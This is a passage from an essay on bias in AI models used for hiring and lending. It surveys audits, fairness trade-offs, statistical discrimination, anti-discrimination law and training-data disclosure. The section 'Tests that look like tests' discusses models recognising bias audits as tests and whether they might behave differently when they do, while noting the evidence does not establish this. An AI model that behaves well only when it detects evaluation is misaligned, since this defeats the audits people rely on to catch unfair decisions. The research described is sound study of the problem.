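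Bone and colleagues also measured how often the models rejected the same people. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models came to agree more about qualifications. Among the post-trained models, the share was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Employers may therefore reject the same applicants even if each employer uses a different model.

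### Other routes from text to decision

Before chatbots became common, companies often adapted a pretrained model by training it further on records from the task at hand. In that setting, the pretraining text seemed to matter little. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) tested this on tasks such as predicting people's occupations from their online biographies. Bias in the task's records explained most of the bias in the results, and reducing the pretrained model's bias beforehand had a limited effect.

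Keller's situation is closer to that of an employer that only writes a prompt and adds no such records. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found that a pretrained model's biases can carry over into its answers when it is only prompted, and that none of the corrective prompts they tried reduced this consistently.

A model can also become biased without learning from biased people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Language models showed it even when the text they were given described it as a mistake. Models given detailed scientific reports on loss aversion showed a larger bias when the report had found a larger one. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test this for race or sex, but if prejudice against groups works the same way, a report that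 documents discrimination in order to condemn it might also teach a model to discriminate. Counting the hostile sentences in a collection of text would then not be enough to judge whether it could bias a model.

### When an audit finds nothing

Vohra and Ravikiran's audit is the most careful attempt so far to find a gap between demographic groups in recent models' decisions. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage, using names that suggested White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women. Two of the models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, have weights that anyone can download. The other three, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, are commercial.

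An earlier benchmark on charitable aid prompted the study. In that benchmark, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to know whether the same reversal would occur in decisions that regulators care about.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, one for each combination of four groups, three kinds of decision and three formats. About two would look significant by chance at the usual threshold (36 × 0.05 = 1.8), so they applied a stricter standard to the whole set. None of the 36 met it. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the data were compatible with a racial gap of at most half a percentage point in either direction.

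A null result can mean that there is no bias, or that the test was too weak to find it. Vohra and Ravikiran used two methods to distinguish these possibilities. In the first, they added a known bias to the data from the emergency rankings and checked whether their analysis would recover it. When they added a difference of 0.50 positions, the analysis found 0.48, and when they added 0.25, it found 0.19. At 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were close, but the analysis could not distinguish them from zero. The audit would therefore have detected a large bias in the rankings but might have missed a small one.

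The second method was an equivalence test. Researchers choose the smallest effect they want to rule out, then calculate the range of effects that fit the data. If the whole range is smaller than the chosen effect, they can rule that effect out. Vohra and Ravikiran took their thresholds from the charity benchmark. For hiring ratings, the threshold was 0.090 points on a five-point scale and the range reached 0.084, so they could only just rule out an effect of that size. For hiring rankings, they could rule out an effect of 0.067 positions because the range reached only 0.052, but they had to collect more data than originally planned. They could not rule out an effect of that size in the rankings for lending or emergency care.

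Their best estimate was that Black-sounding names raised hiring ratings by 0.047 points, in the same direction as most of Gao and colleagues' results. The estimate didn't meet the stricter standard, but the equivalence test doesn't rule out an effect of that size. The audit therefore supports the claim that any effect of names in these five models is small, but not that it is zero.

### Tests that look like tests

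Vohra and Ravikiran repeatedly asked models to rank four job candidates with identical CVs but different names, one for each racial group. The instructions allowed ties, and the models ranked the four candidates equal every time. When the researchers later asked what the request had been for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases.

The models also ranked four candidates equal every time when the CVs differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they described those requests as fairness tests just as often. Otherwise identical CVs deserve equal ranks, so the ties don't show how a model would treat applicants who really differ. The identical CVs always came with an obvious test, so either could have caused the ties, and the results don't establish that the models hide prejudice when they detect a test.

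The researchers therefore disguised the comparison. They varied the quality of the four CVs and rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. No single request looked like an audit, and in their own words the models described only 2% of these requests as fairness tests. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the models picked fairness for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of similar requests that contained no racial comparison. The list itself was therefore prompting the answer.

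This problem is smaller for audits that show a model one application at a time, as Gao and colleagues' audit did. When models described Vohra and Ravikiran's single applications in their own words, they never called one a fairness test.

An irrelevant detail, the order in which candidates were listed, also affected the disguised rankings. Being first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions. In standard units, this effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the data were too noisy to show that the order effect was really larger. An employer that always lists applicants alphabetically could give Anna Abbott a slight advantage over Anna Zimmer.

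### Realistic detail and larger gaps

Audits with short, simple prompts may miss bias that appears in ordinary use. Karvonen and Marks began with simple tests in which every prompt warned against discrimination, and found almost no gap by race or gender. They then added details a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the warnings still in place, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, all favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

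Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's company description and answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and returned when Karvonen and Marks also told them to be highly selective. Deleting the description's phrases about welcoming people of all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the gap, made little difference.

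An employer could not have discovered this bias by reading the models' explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the explanations mentioned race or sex. Removing the name from the CV may not help, because models also favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group of Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown or Emory.

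Karvonen and Marks found a remedy that worked better than a warning. They identified the patterns in a model's internal numbers that distinguish Black from White names and women's from men's, and set them to a neutral value while the model worked. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points, including those caused by college membership, and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an employer using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

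Other studies have found smaller gaps. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) gave leading models about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. Karvonen and Marks put the resulting gaps at 1 to 2%. Women's names tended to raise scores, while names suggesting Black men lowered them. An audit that reports only an average for Black candidates could miss the lower scores for Black men, because the higher scores for Black women would offset them.

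*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,909 decisions from four models on hiring, lending and emergency care. In four hiring tests, the names affected the scores more consistently than chance would explain, and candidates with White men's names came last each time. The highest and lowest groups differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of those tests, however, a model selected 50.0% of White men and 64.6% of Black women, a ratio of 77%, which is below the 80% rule of thumb. The researchers used just 24 invented candidates for hiring and think a repeat of the study might not confirm which group came last.

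The wording of the employer's advertisement can also change the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small models rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. When the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women scored 6.72 and men 6.85. When it used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women scored 7.53 and men 7.11. If Keller's employer asked for a "decisive" inspector, she might lose an advantage the other wording would have given her.

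For race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared advertisements that welcomed under-represented applicants with ones that asked for a "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished" style. The second kind lowered Black candidates' scores from 8.45 to 6.25 and White candidates' from 7.16 to 6.16. They call this a penalty on non-White candidates, and the fall was more than twice as large for Black candidates as for White candidates. But White candidates had the lowest score with both kinds of advertisement. The exclusionary wording removed most of the advantage that the inclusive wording had given non-White candidates.

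Medical audits have also produced mixed results. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gap in decisions about emergency patients. Morla and colleagues found none either, but their test could have detected only a large gap. They also cite EQUITRIAGE, an audit that changed the patient's sex in descriptions based on real emergency visits and did find measurable differences in how urgently models treated the case. This may be because its cases were more detailed than the short invented summaries in the other two audits.

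### Why the audits disagree

Models respond very differently to different signs of race, such as a Black-sounding name on a CV, the word "Black" in a form, a college or a dialect. They usually give a Black-sounding name no penalty or a small advantage, but they judge people who write in a Black dialect harshly.

Explicit labels can make a model's output kinder or harsher. Hofmann and colleagues found that models gave kinder descriptions when the group was named, while Kondapally and colleagues found that models gave harsher ratings when the dialect was named. The models may have had different associations with the two labels, since the first described people and the second described a piece of writing.

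The format of the question also affects how much bias appears. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025) found that models that appear unbiased when asked directly still form biased associations, and Vohra and Ravikiran note that comparisons reveal these better than single judgments. Asking models to compare two tweets increased dialect bias, but asking them to compare CVs under different names produced no clear gap. This may be because tweets in different dialects differ throughout, while a name is one small detail in a CV.

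Comparing candidates also introduces errors. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that four models chose the stronger of two CVs far more often when it came second. Two of the models usually chose even the weaker CV when it came second. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested favoured the first candidate, so an employer can't correct for position without testing its own model. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of Indian surnames linked to caste, but some individual scores differed widely. One model gave the same weakened CV 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards from a very large number of scores, where extreme examples are easy to find.

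Studies of the same model can also reach different results. Gao and colleagues found no racial gap in Llama 3.3 70B, while *FAIRE* (2025) reports that the model gave CVs lower scores when they were altered to suggest a Black or Asian applicant. But the model scored altered CVs lower than the originals for every racial group, so the alteration itself may have caused some of the drop.

Some disagreements come from mistakes in the audits. In one side test, Vohra and Ravikiran found that a new wording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 standard deviations. They then noticed that the applications with Black-sounding names happened to be weaker, and after they corrected for this, the effect was 0.01. Morla and colleagues caught a different error in their own draft. They had compared the spread among six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The spread among six random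 numbers is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so this mismatch accounted for most of the apparent bias.

### How well the text predicts the decision

In audits of models released since 2024, the models penalised some of the groups that their training text demeans but not others. Knowing that the text is prejudiced is therefore not enough to predict which groups a model will penalise.

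| Sign in the application | Usual result | As prejudiced text would suggest? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-sounding name | No gap or a small advantage | No |
| Woman's name | No gap or an advantage | No |
| African American English | Harsher ratings of character | Yes |
| Stated disability | A small penalty on average | Yes, but not in every model |
| Early graduation year | A penalty | Partly, since post-training added most of it |

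All of these effects seem to depend on pretraining text, because a model can treat Black-sounding and White-sounding names differently only if it has learned from text to tell them apart. The gaps shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the patterns that separate the groups, which supports this explanation. But which group gains also depends on post-training, the prompt, the job advertisement and what else is in the application.

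The second premise of the case for waiting therefore holds in its cautious form, which is that biased text can lead to biased decisions. The dialect experiments and the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 are the best evidence that it sometimes does. But a model trained on text that demeans a group won't necessarily penalise that group, and a model that favours the group isn't necessarily fair. If an employer's model prefers Anna Keller to Thomas Keller because she is a woman, he has the same complaint about disparate treatment that she would have had in 2023.

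This strengthens the demand to test models' behaviour more than the demand to disclose their training text. A useful test would use the employer's own prompt, advertisement and kind of application, since changing any of them can change the gap. It would also cover more than names. Knowledge of the training text has predicted a model's judgments best for dialect, but Kondapally and colleagues' retest measured only ratings of tweets, so it is unclear whether newer models would repeat the job matches and verdicts that Hofmann and colleagues recorded.

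## Whether an accurate group pattern may decide an individual's case

A model can also learn group patterns that are true. The gender associations in Caliskan and colleagues' word vectors closely tracked the real share of women in 50 occupations, and a lender's records may accurately show that one group repays loans more often than another. Better data wouldn't remove such a difference, so anyone who objects to using it needs a different argument from the one against prejudiced text.

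### Two applicants with the same file

Suppose a lender's customers belong to two groups. In group A, 80% repay their loans, and in group B, 70% do. The lender rates each credit file as strong or weak. In both groups, 90% of the people who repay have a strong file, as do 30% of those who default. Anna Keller, who belongs to group B, applies with a strong file.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives her chance of repaying:

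**P(repays | strong file) = P(strong file | repays) × P(repays) ÷ P(strong file)**

The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 applicants from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong file, repay | 720 | 630 |
| Strong file, default | 60 | 90 |
| Weak file, repay | 80 | 70 |
| Weak file, default | 140 | 210 |
| Chance of repaying with a strong file | 720 ÷ 780 = 92.3% | 630 ÷ 720 = 87.5% |

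The cautious lender described earlier gains $1,000 from a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on an unpaid one, so it lends only when the chance of repayment is above 90%. It refuses Keller, who is in group B, but lends to an applicant from group A with the same file, although both estimates are right. Since no file is better than a strong one, nobody in group B can borrow from this lender.

The lender could ignore the groups and lend to all 1,500 people with strong files. Of these, 1,350 repay, which is exactly 90%, so the lender would earn nothing. Lending only to those in group A earns $180,000, so ignoring the groups would cost the lender that amount. It would also give loans to 630 people in group B who would repay them and 90 who wouldn't.

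### When the records are wrong

Suppose instead that group B also repays at 80%, and that the 70% figure comes from faulty records. Of the 300 people in group B whom the lender marked as defaulters, 100 had paid in full at a branch that failed to enter the payments. If 30 of those 100 had strong files, the same proportion as among the other recorded defaulters, then 660 of the 720 people with strong files repaid, or 91.7%. This rate puts Keller above the cut-off, so refusing her is a mistake even by the lender's own standard. Lending to all 720 would earn the lender $120,000.

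The lender's table looks the same as before. A model trained on these records would still put Keller's chance at 87.5%, and a test against the same records would confirm the figure. The lender has to check the actual payments to find out which situation it is in.

### Two assumptions about data

Where nobody can make such a check, people rely on an assumption about how the data relate to the world. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) describe two common assumptions in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, which are often impossible to observe, from the measurements that stand in for them. For example, a college may care about an applicant's perseverance but have only the applicant's answers to a questionnaire about it.

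Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions a college could make about its data. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the data show people roughly as they are. A college that accepts this can treat test scores and school grades as a good guide to ability, and can be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so any difference between them in the data is a distortion. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African American students. A college that assumes the groups are equal can avoid discrimination by giving them similar results.

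Either assumption does harm if it is false. A lender that trusts its records will wrongly refuse Keller if the branch lost the payments, and one that assumes the groups are equal will lose $180,000 on group B if the 70% figure is correct. Friedler and colleagues point out that equalising results when the groups really differ discriminates against the group that is better at the task. The groups may also really differ, but by less than the records show.

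"We're all equal" can be a moral claim as well as a factual one. Someone may accept that two groups of applicants differ today but think that the difference comes from the quality of their local schools and that no applicant should suffer for it. Evidence about the applicants can refute the factual claim but not the moral one. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that people who want similar individuals treated alike and people who want groups treated alike often disagree because they make different assumptions of this kind, not because their ideals conflict.

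### The case for using the pattern

Economists call the lender's behaviour statistical discrimination: judging a person partly by the average of their group because information about the individual is incomplete. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory in the early 1970s. It explains how an employer or lender can treat groups differently without disliking anyone. This lender would accept Keller once she produced evidence that took her past 90%, whereas a prejudiced lender would turn her away even if her loan were profitable.

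Defenders of the practice can add that all evidence about people works by generalising. A lender uses a credit file to predict how someone will behave from how other people with similar files behaved. Even so, 60 of the 780 people in group A with strong files default. If the lender may judge Keller by what those strangers did, opponents must explain why it may not also consider what other people in group B did.

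Ignoring the pattern can also hurt people. Defaulting harms borrowers as well as lenders, and 90 people in group B would default. If slightly more applicants came from group B than from group A, the combined repayment rate for strong files would fall below 90%, and a lender that ignored the groups would have to refuse everybody.

These are good reasons to think the lender is behaving rationally, but they don't show who should bear the consequences of its ignorance about individuals. At present, those consequences fall on the 630 reliable borrowers with strong files in group B.

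### What a true statistic leaves out

Munton (2019) argues in *Beyond accuracy* that a belief in a correct statistic can still be faulty. Anyone who believes that 70% of group B repay their loans also has some idea, usually unstated, of the circumstances in which the figure holds. Munton calls a statistic projectable to new cases when it can legitimately be extended to them. Suppose many of group B's borrowers worked at a factory that closed. The 70% figure is correct, but a lender that treats it as a fact about what people in group B are like will misjudge those who worked elsewhere. The same error can occur with statistics that have nothing to do with race or sex. Language models may be prone to this error because people often repeat a figure in writing without the circumstances that produced it.

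Keller also belongs to more than one group. If 95% of sluice inspectors repay their loans and she is one, the lender has to decide which figure to start from. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*, Bolinger (2019) considers the argument that crime statistics partly excuse someone who mistakes a member of a particular group for an attacker. Bolinger replies that most demographic statistics have not overcome the reference class problem. A lender can answer this objection if it has compared several ways of grouping its customers and found that the one it uses predicts repayment best. Training a language model on text about group B does not provide such a comparison.

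### The historian at the Cosmos Club

Much of the philosophical debate concerns what happened to the historian John Hope Franklin at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he gave a dinner the night before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A White woman handed him her coat check and told him to bring her coat. Franklin was Black, as were nearly all the club's attendants but very few of its members.

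Basu's *Radical Moral Encroachment* describes a similar club where five of the 500 guests one evening are Black, as are all 50 staff. A Black man in the lobby therefore has a 91% chance of being on the staff (50 ÷ 55). Most of us would believe it will rain on a 90% forecast, yet the woman who assumes the man is on the staff seems to have done something wrong.

Basu argues that beliefs need more evidence when more is at stake morally. A diner who merely dislikes nuts is justified in believing a waiter who is "pretty sure" the food has none, but a diner with a deadly allergy isn't, even though both have the same evidence. At the club, the dignity of people it had long excluded is at stake, and that exclusion is also why the figure is 91%. Basu writes, "Facts may not be racist, but they may be products of racism." On this view, the belief wrongs a man even if he does work there.

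Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* puts more weight on the harm mistakes do. She distinguishes having high confidence in something, or credence, from accepting it, which means treating it as settled and no longer looking for evidence against it. If 500 people watch an event and only 25 paid, any given spectator is 95% likely to have sneaked in, but it would be wrong to fine him on that basis alone. Being mistaken for an attendant once does much less harm than an undeserved fine, but strangers make this assumption about Black professionals repeatedly, and together these mistakes deprive them of status and opportunities. Bolinger concludes that the woman shouldn't have accepted that Franklin was an attendant, even if she was entitled to think it very likely.

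Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, defends the traditional view that only considerations that bear on whether a belief is true can justify it. She discusses a waiter who reads that Black diners tip less on average, predicts a low tip from a Black customer and is right. Gardiner accepts that such beliefs can have moral faults, but argues that we can't judge them apart from the wider understanding they belong to. It might matter, for example, how the waiter explains the difference in tips. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* raises the further difficulty that, for some racial generalisations, high moral stakes seem to make a belief easier to justify.

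The lender can avoid part of this dispute because it doesn't need to believe that Keller will default. It thinks she will probably repay and refuses her because a default would be expensive. Bolinger's argument gives it no reason to change the 87.5%. But it does give the lender a reason to reconsider the cut-off, which so far reflects only the lender's own money. If *c* is the value it places on the harm of refusing someone who would have repaid, it should lend when

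**p × (gain + c) > (1 − p) × loss**

At 87.5%, the loan to Keller is justified once *c* exceeds about $286. The lender could apply the new cut-off to both groups without changing any estimates.

Fritz and Jackson (2021) consider whether moral stakes can affect credences as well as beliefs. If they can, the lender might have to raise its credence above 87.5%, even though that figure is accurate.

A model's output can blur the distinction between being confident that something is true and accepting it as true. If the output is "no" or a summary containing "high risk," a loan officer may treat a mere probability as settled.

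### Why accurate scores can produce unequal mistakes

Anyone who wants the lender to treat both groups fairly has to decide how to measure fairness. The lender's estimates are calibrated, which means that 87.5% of the people given an 87.5% chance of repaying do repay. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three fairness conditions. The first is that estimates are calibrated within each group, so that a given score indicates the same chance of repayment in both. The second is that people who will repay get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who will default do too.

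The lender fails both of these conditions. People who repay get an average score of 86.7% in group A and 81.3% in group B. Reliable borrowers in group B score lower because others in their group default. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no method can meet all three conditions unless the groups have the same underlying rate or the predictions are perfect. The proof applies to human judgment too, so replacing the model with a loan officer wouldn't solve the problem.

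Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Applied to loans, her equation is

**share of defaulters approved = [r ÷ (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × share of repayers approved**

where r is the group's repayment rate and v is the share of its approved applicants who repay. If r differs between two groups and v is the same, the two approval shares can't both match.

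A less cautious lender, with a cut-off of 80%, shows the conflict. It lends to everyone with a strong file, so in each group it approves 90% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters. The error rates are equal, but 92.3% of its borrowers in group A repay and only 87.5% of those in group B. To reach 92.3% in group B while still approving 90% of the repayers, it would have to approve 17.5% of that group's defaulters, which would make the error rates unequal.

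A dispute of this kind arose over COMPAS, the rearrest score that Rudin criticised. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who weren't rearrested, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Chouldechova shows that because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data were rearrested, a rating that predicted equally well for both groups had to produce unequal error rates. She thinks it may sometimes be best to give up equal predictive value. Courts could do so by using a different cut-off for each race, though that would be open disparate treatment.

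These figures count arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the gap between 51% and 39% may be partly an artefact of that difference. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) adds that the true rate of reoffending usually can't be measured, so the choice between the two assumptions about data arises again.

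The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal predictive value is the wrong test, because it concerns what to believe about people, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. She proposes comparing the ratio of the two kinds of error across groups instead. In group A, the cautious lender approves 60 people who default and refuses 80 who would repay. In group B, it approves no defaulters and refuses all 700 who would repay. Hellman would treat this imbalance as a reason to suspect unfairness, though not as proof.

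She also notes that greater accuracy reduces the problem. If 10% of defaulters had strong files instead of 30%, Keller's chance of repaying would be 95.5% and she would get the loan. The lender may therefore do more for group B by collecting better information about individuals than by arguing over which measure to equalise. Until then, somebody must choose a measure, and Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that policy documents on AI give little guidance on how to do so.

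### Women's pensions

American law has sometimes forbidden decisions based on an accurate generalisation. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, figures from the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power showed that its female employees would live a few years longer than its male employees on average, so their pensions would cost more. The department therefore made women contribute more than men in similar positions, 15% more according to *Manhart Case Brief Submitted By Society and Academy* (Grubbs, 1978). Marie Manhart, an employee, sued under Title VII.

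In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that women as a class live longer than men, but still ruled against the department for making women contribute more to its pension plan. Title VII protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man, so they had paid extra for years of pension they would never collect. In *Arizona v. Norris* (1983), the Court extended the rule to plans in which women contributed the same as men but received less each month.

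Insurers and the Society of Actuaries filed briefs in *Manhart*, and their concern was reasonable. Women live longer on average, so if everyone pays the same for the same monthly pension, men as a group pay for part of the women's. But insurance always moves money from people who turn out to need less to people who turn out to need more. Justice John Paul Stevens also noted that much of the difference in lifespan seemed to come from smoking, which was more common among men. Sex was partly a stand-in for a habit the department could have asked about, which is the kind of mistake Munton describes.

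*Manhart* concerned employment, but federal credit law also forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. The lender couldn't use the 70% figure against Keller if groups A and B were two races, however accurate the figure was, but it generally could if they were homeowners and tenants.

The principle that a fact about a group is not enough to decide an individual's case can't explain this difference by itself. Taken literally, it would also forbid the use of credit files, because some people with weak files repay. Bolinger offers a better explanation. Race and sex are visible and usually lifelong, and many strangers use them as shortcuts when judging people, so the resulting mistakes fall on the same people repeatedly. Someone refused a loan for being a tenant is less likely to meet the same assumption at work, in shops and from the police.

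Eidelson argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that treating someone as an individual means taking due account of what her own choices reveal about her, and that this does not in itself require ignoring her race. By that standard, the cautious lender's worst fault may be that nothing Keller has done with her money could have changed its answer.

### How decisions create the records

A lender can check its estimates only for the people it lends to. If it refuses everyone in group B, next year's model learns from the same 70% figure as this year's.

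The lender could test the figure by making some loans to people in group B with strong files. If the 87.5% is right, each loan will lose $250 on average. A hundred loans would cost $25,000 and give an estimate accurate to within about six or seven points, too rough to distinguish 87.5% from 91.7%. A thousand would narrow the margin to about two points but cost $250,000. Few lenders would pay that much to learn whether they had been unfair, although regulators could require a test or share its cost.

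Decisions based on a group pattern can also make it true. Suppose that 80% of group B would repay a loan at the ordinary interest rate, but only 70% could repay at a higher one. A lender that expects 70% to repay charges the group the higher rate, and 70% repay. Its forecast is accurate every year, partly because it charges the higher rate. People in group B may also put less effort into building a good credit record if even the best one won't get them a loan.

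*The Specter of Normative Conflict* argues that unjust social structures shape the evidence people see in ways that reinforce racist and sexist beliefs, as the exclusion of Black members did at the club in Basu's example. If a policing model learns from unequal arrests and the police send more patrols to the places it marks as dangerous, they will make more arrests there, regardless of how much crime actually occurs.

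*Lost in (Modal) Space* (Munton, 2023) suggests why such loops are hard to notice for the people involved in them. It argues that keeping beliefs in proportion to the evidence can help people know how the world is while making it harder to learn how it could be. Ten years of data on expensive loans contain very little about how group B would have repaid cheap ones. If the lender records the terms of each loan and which decisions a model influenced, whoever trains the next model can at least see that the cheap loans are missing.

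## What disclosure of training data would show, and how much is disclosed

Developers of language models seldom publish anything about their training text comparable to the list a lender can make of loans missing from its records. Some supporters of waiting want to keep the models out of consequential decisions until developers do. That condition is reasonable only if developers can meet it and the disclosures would help someone like Anna Keller.

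### What companies disclose now

The most systematic survey of disclosure is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they make public. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that fall may come from a harder test, since the researchers kept only nine of the old questions unchanged and made several others stricter. But seven companies reported on themselves, compared with 14 in 2024, and some had stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

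Training data was among the lowest-scoring topics. Companies averaged 31% on the twelve questions about how they got their data. Five other questions covered the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider has direct access, and whether the description is good enough to rebuild the collection. Companies averaged 15% on these, and eight of the 13 scored zero.

| Company and model | How it got the data | What the data are like |
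|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a California law has since required companies to publish a little more. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can answer every question. The three highest scorers overall, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may insist on answers that users of a free chat app would not ask for.

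Keller's employer couldn't tell how often the text mentions women even from full marks on the index, because only one of the index's questions about data, the one on languages, concerns which groups the text represents.

Companies that let anyone download a model don't necessarily publish its training data. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek release their models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, yet they averaged only 30 points on the whole index. With the weights, outsiders can test a model as often as they like and examine its internal workings, but they can't search its training text. For that they need a fully open model such as Olmo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also publishes the text. Wan and colleagues didn't score Olmo because the index covers only companies and the institute is a non-profit.

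### Why developers keep their data private

One reason companies withhold details of their training data is competition. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports xAI's further argument that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for an unusual source that took some trouble to find, but much less so for Common Crawl, which any rival can download.

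Wan and colleagues think that copyright suits also discourage openness, since a developer that lists its sources may be giving evidence to the people suing it. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. The risk explains why companies stay silent without giving the public a reason to accept it.

Privacy is a better reason for withholding training data, because it protects people other than the developer. Web text contains names, addresses and things people regret posting, and some companies also train on their customers' conversations. If Keller once described an illness on a forum, a public search tool for training text could make that post easier for an employer to find.

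These reasons all count more heavily against publishing the text than against showing it to an inspector who must keep it confidential. Raman and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could give other sensitive information, such as which companies use a model, to regulators or certification bodies instead of the public. Confidential inspection is rare. At most two of the 13 companies in the index earned the point for giving an outsider direct access to their data.

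### Tracing an answer back to the text

Suppose a developer published everything. An investigator who wanted to know why the model turned Keller down could begin by looking for the model's words in the training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that does this for Olmo models. For the largest one it supports, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. It works in five steps:

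1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training text, keeping only the longest version of each. A stretch can't run on past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure how unusual a stretch is, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens, so long stretches with rare words come out on top.
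3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each remaining stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the user's question and the model's answer.

Searching the whole collection each time would make the first step far too slow, so Liu and colleagues prepare an index in advance. In effect, the index has an entry starting at every token in the collection, and the entries are sorted as in a dictionary. The closest match for any phrase is next to where the phrase would go, so the tool only has to check the neighbouring entries. It takes about four and a half seconds to process an average answer of 458 tokens.

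In one example, Olmo wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found documents containing those words, and a user could follow the link to an original web page and judge how reliable it was.

A match proves that the words were in the training text and shows where they came from, but it doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, because it could have learned the fact from many others that worded it differently.

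Hiring decisions are particularly hard to trace. If the model's whole answer is "no", almost every document in the collection could be a match. A longer answer provides more text to search, but the matches may be mostly outside the decision itself. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to an Olmo model's moral judgments and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. Much of the difference is probably because a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, but that shortness also leaves an investigator little text to trace.

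Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at finding the source, because each new name interrupted the match. Prejudice is even harder to trace, because many writers can suggest that women are unsuited to heavy outdoor work without sharing a phrase.

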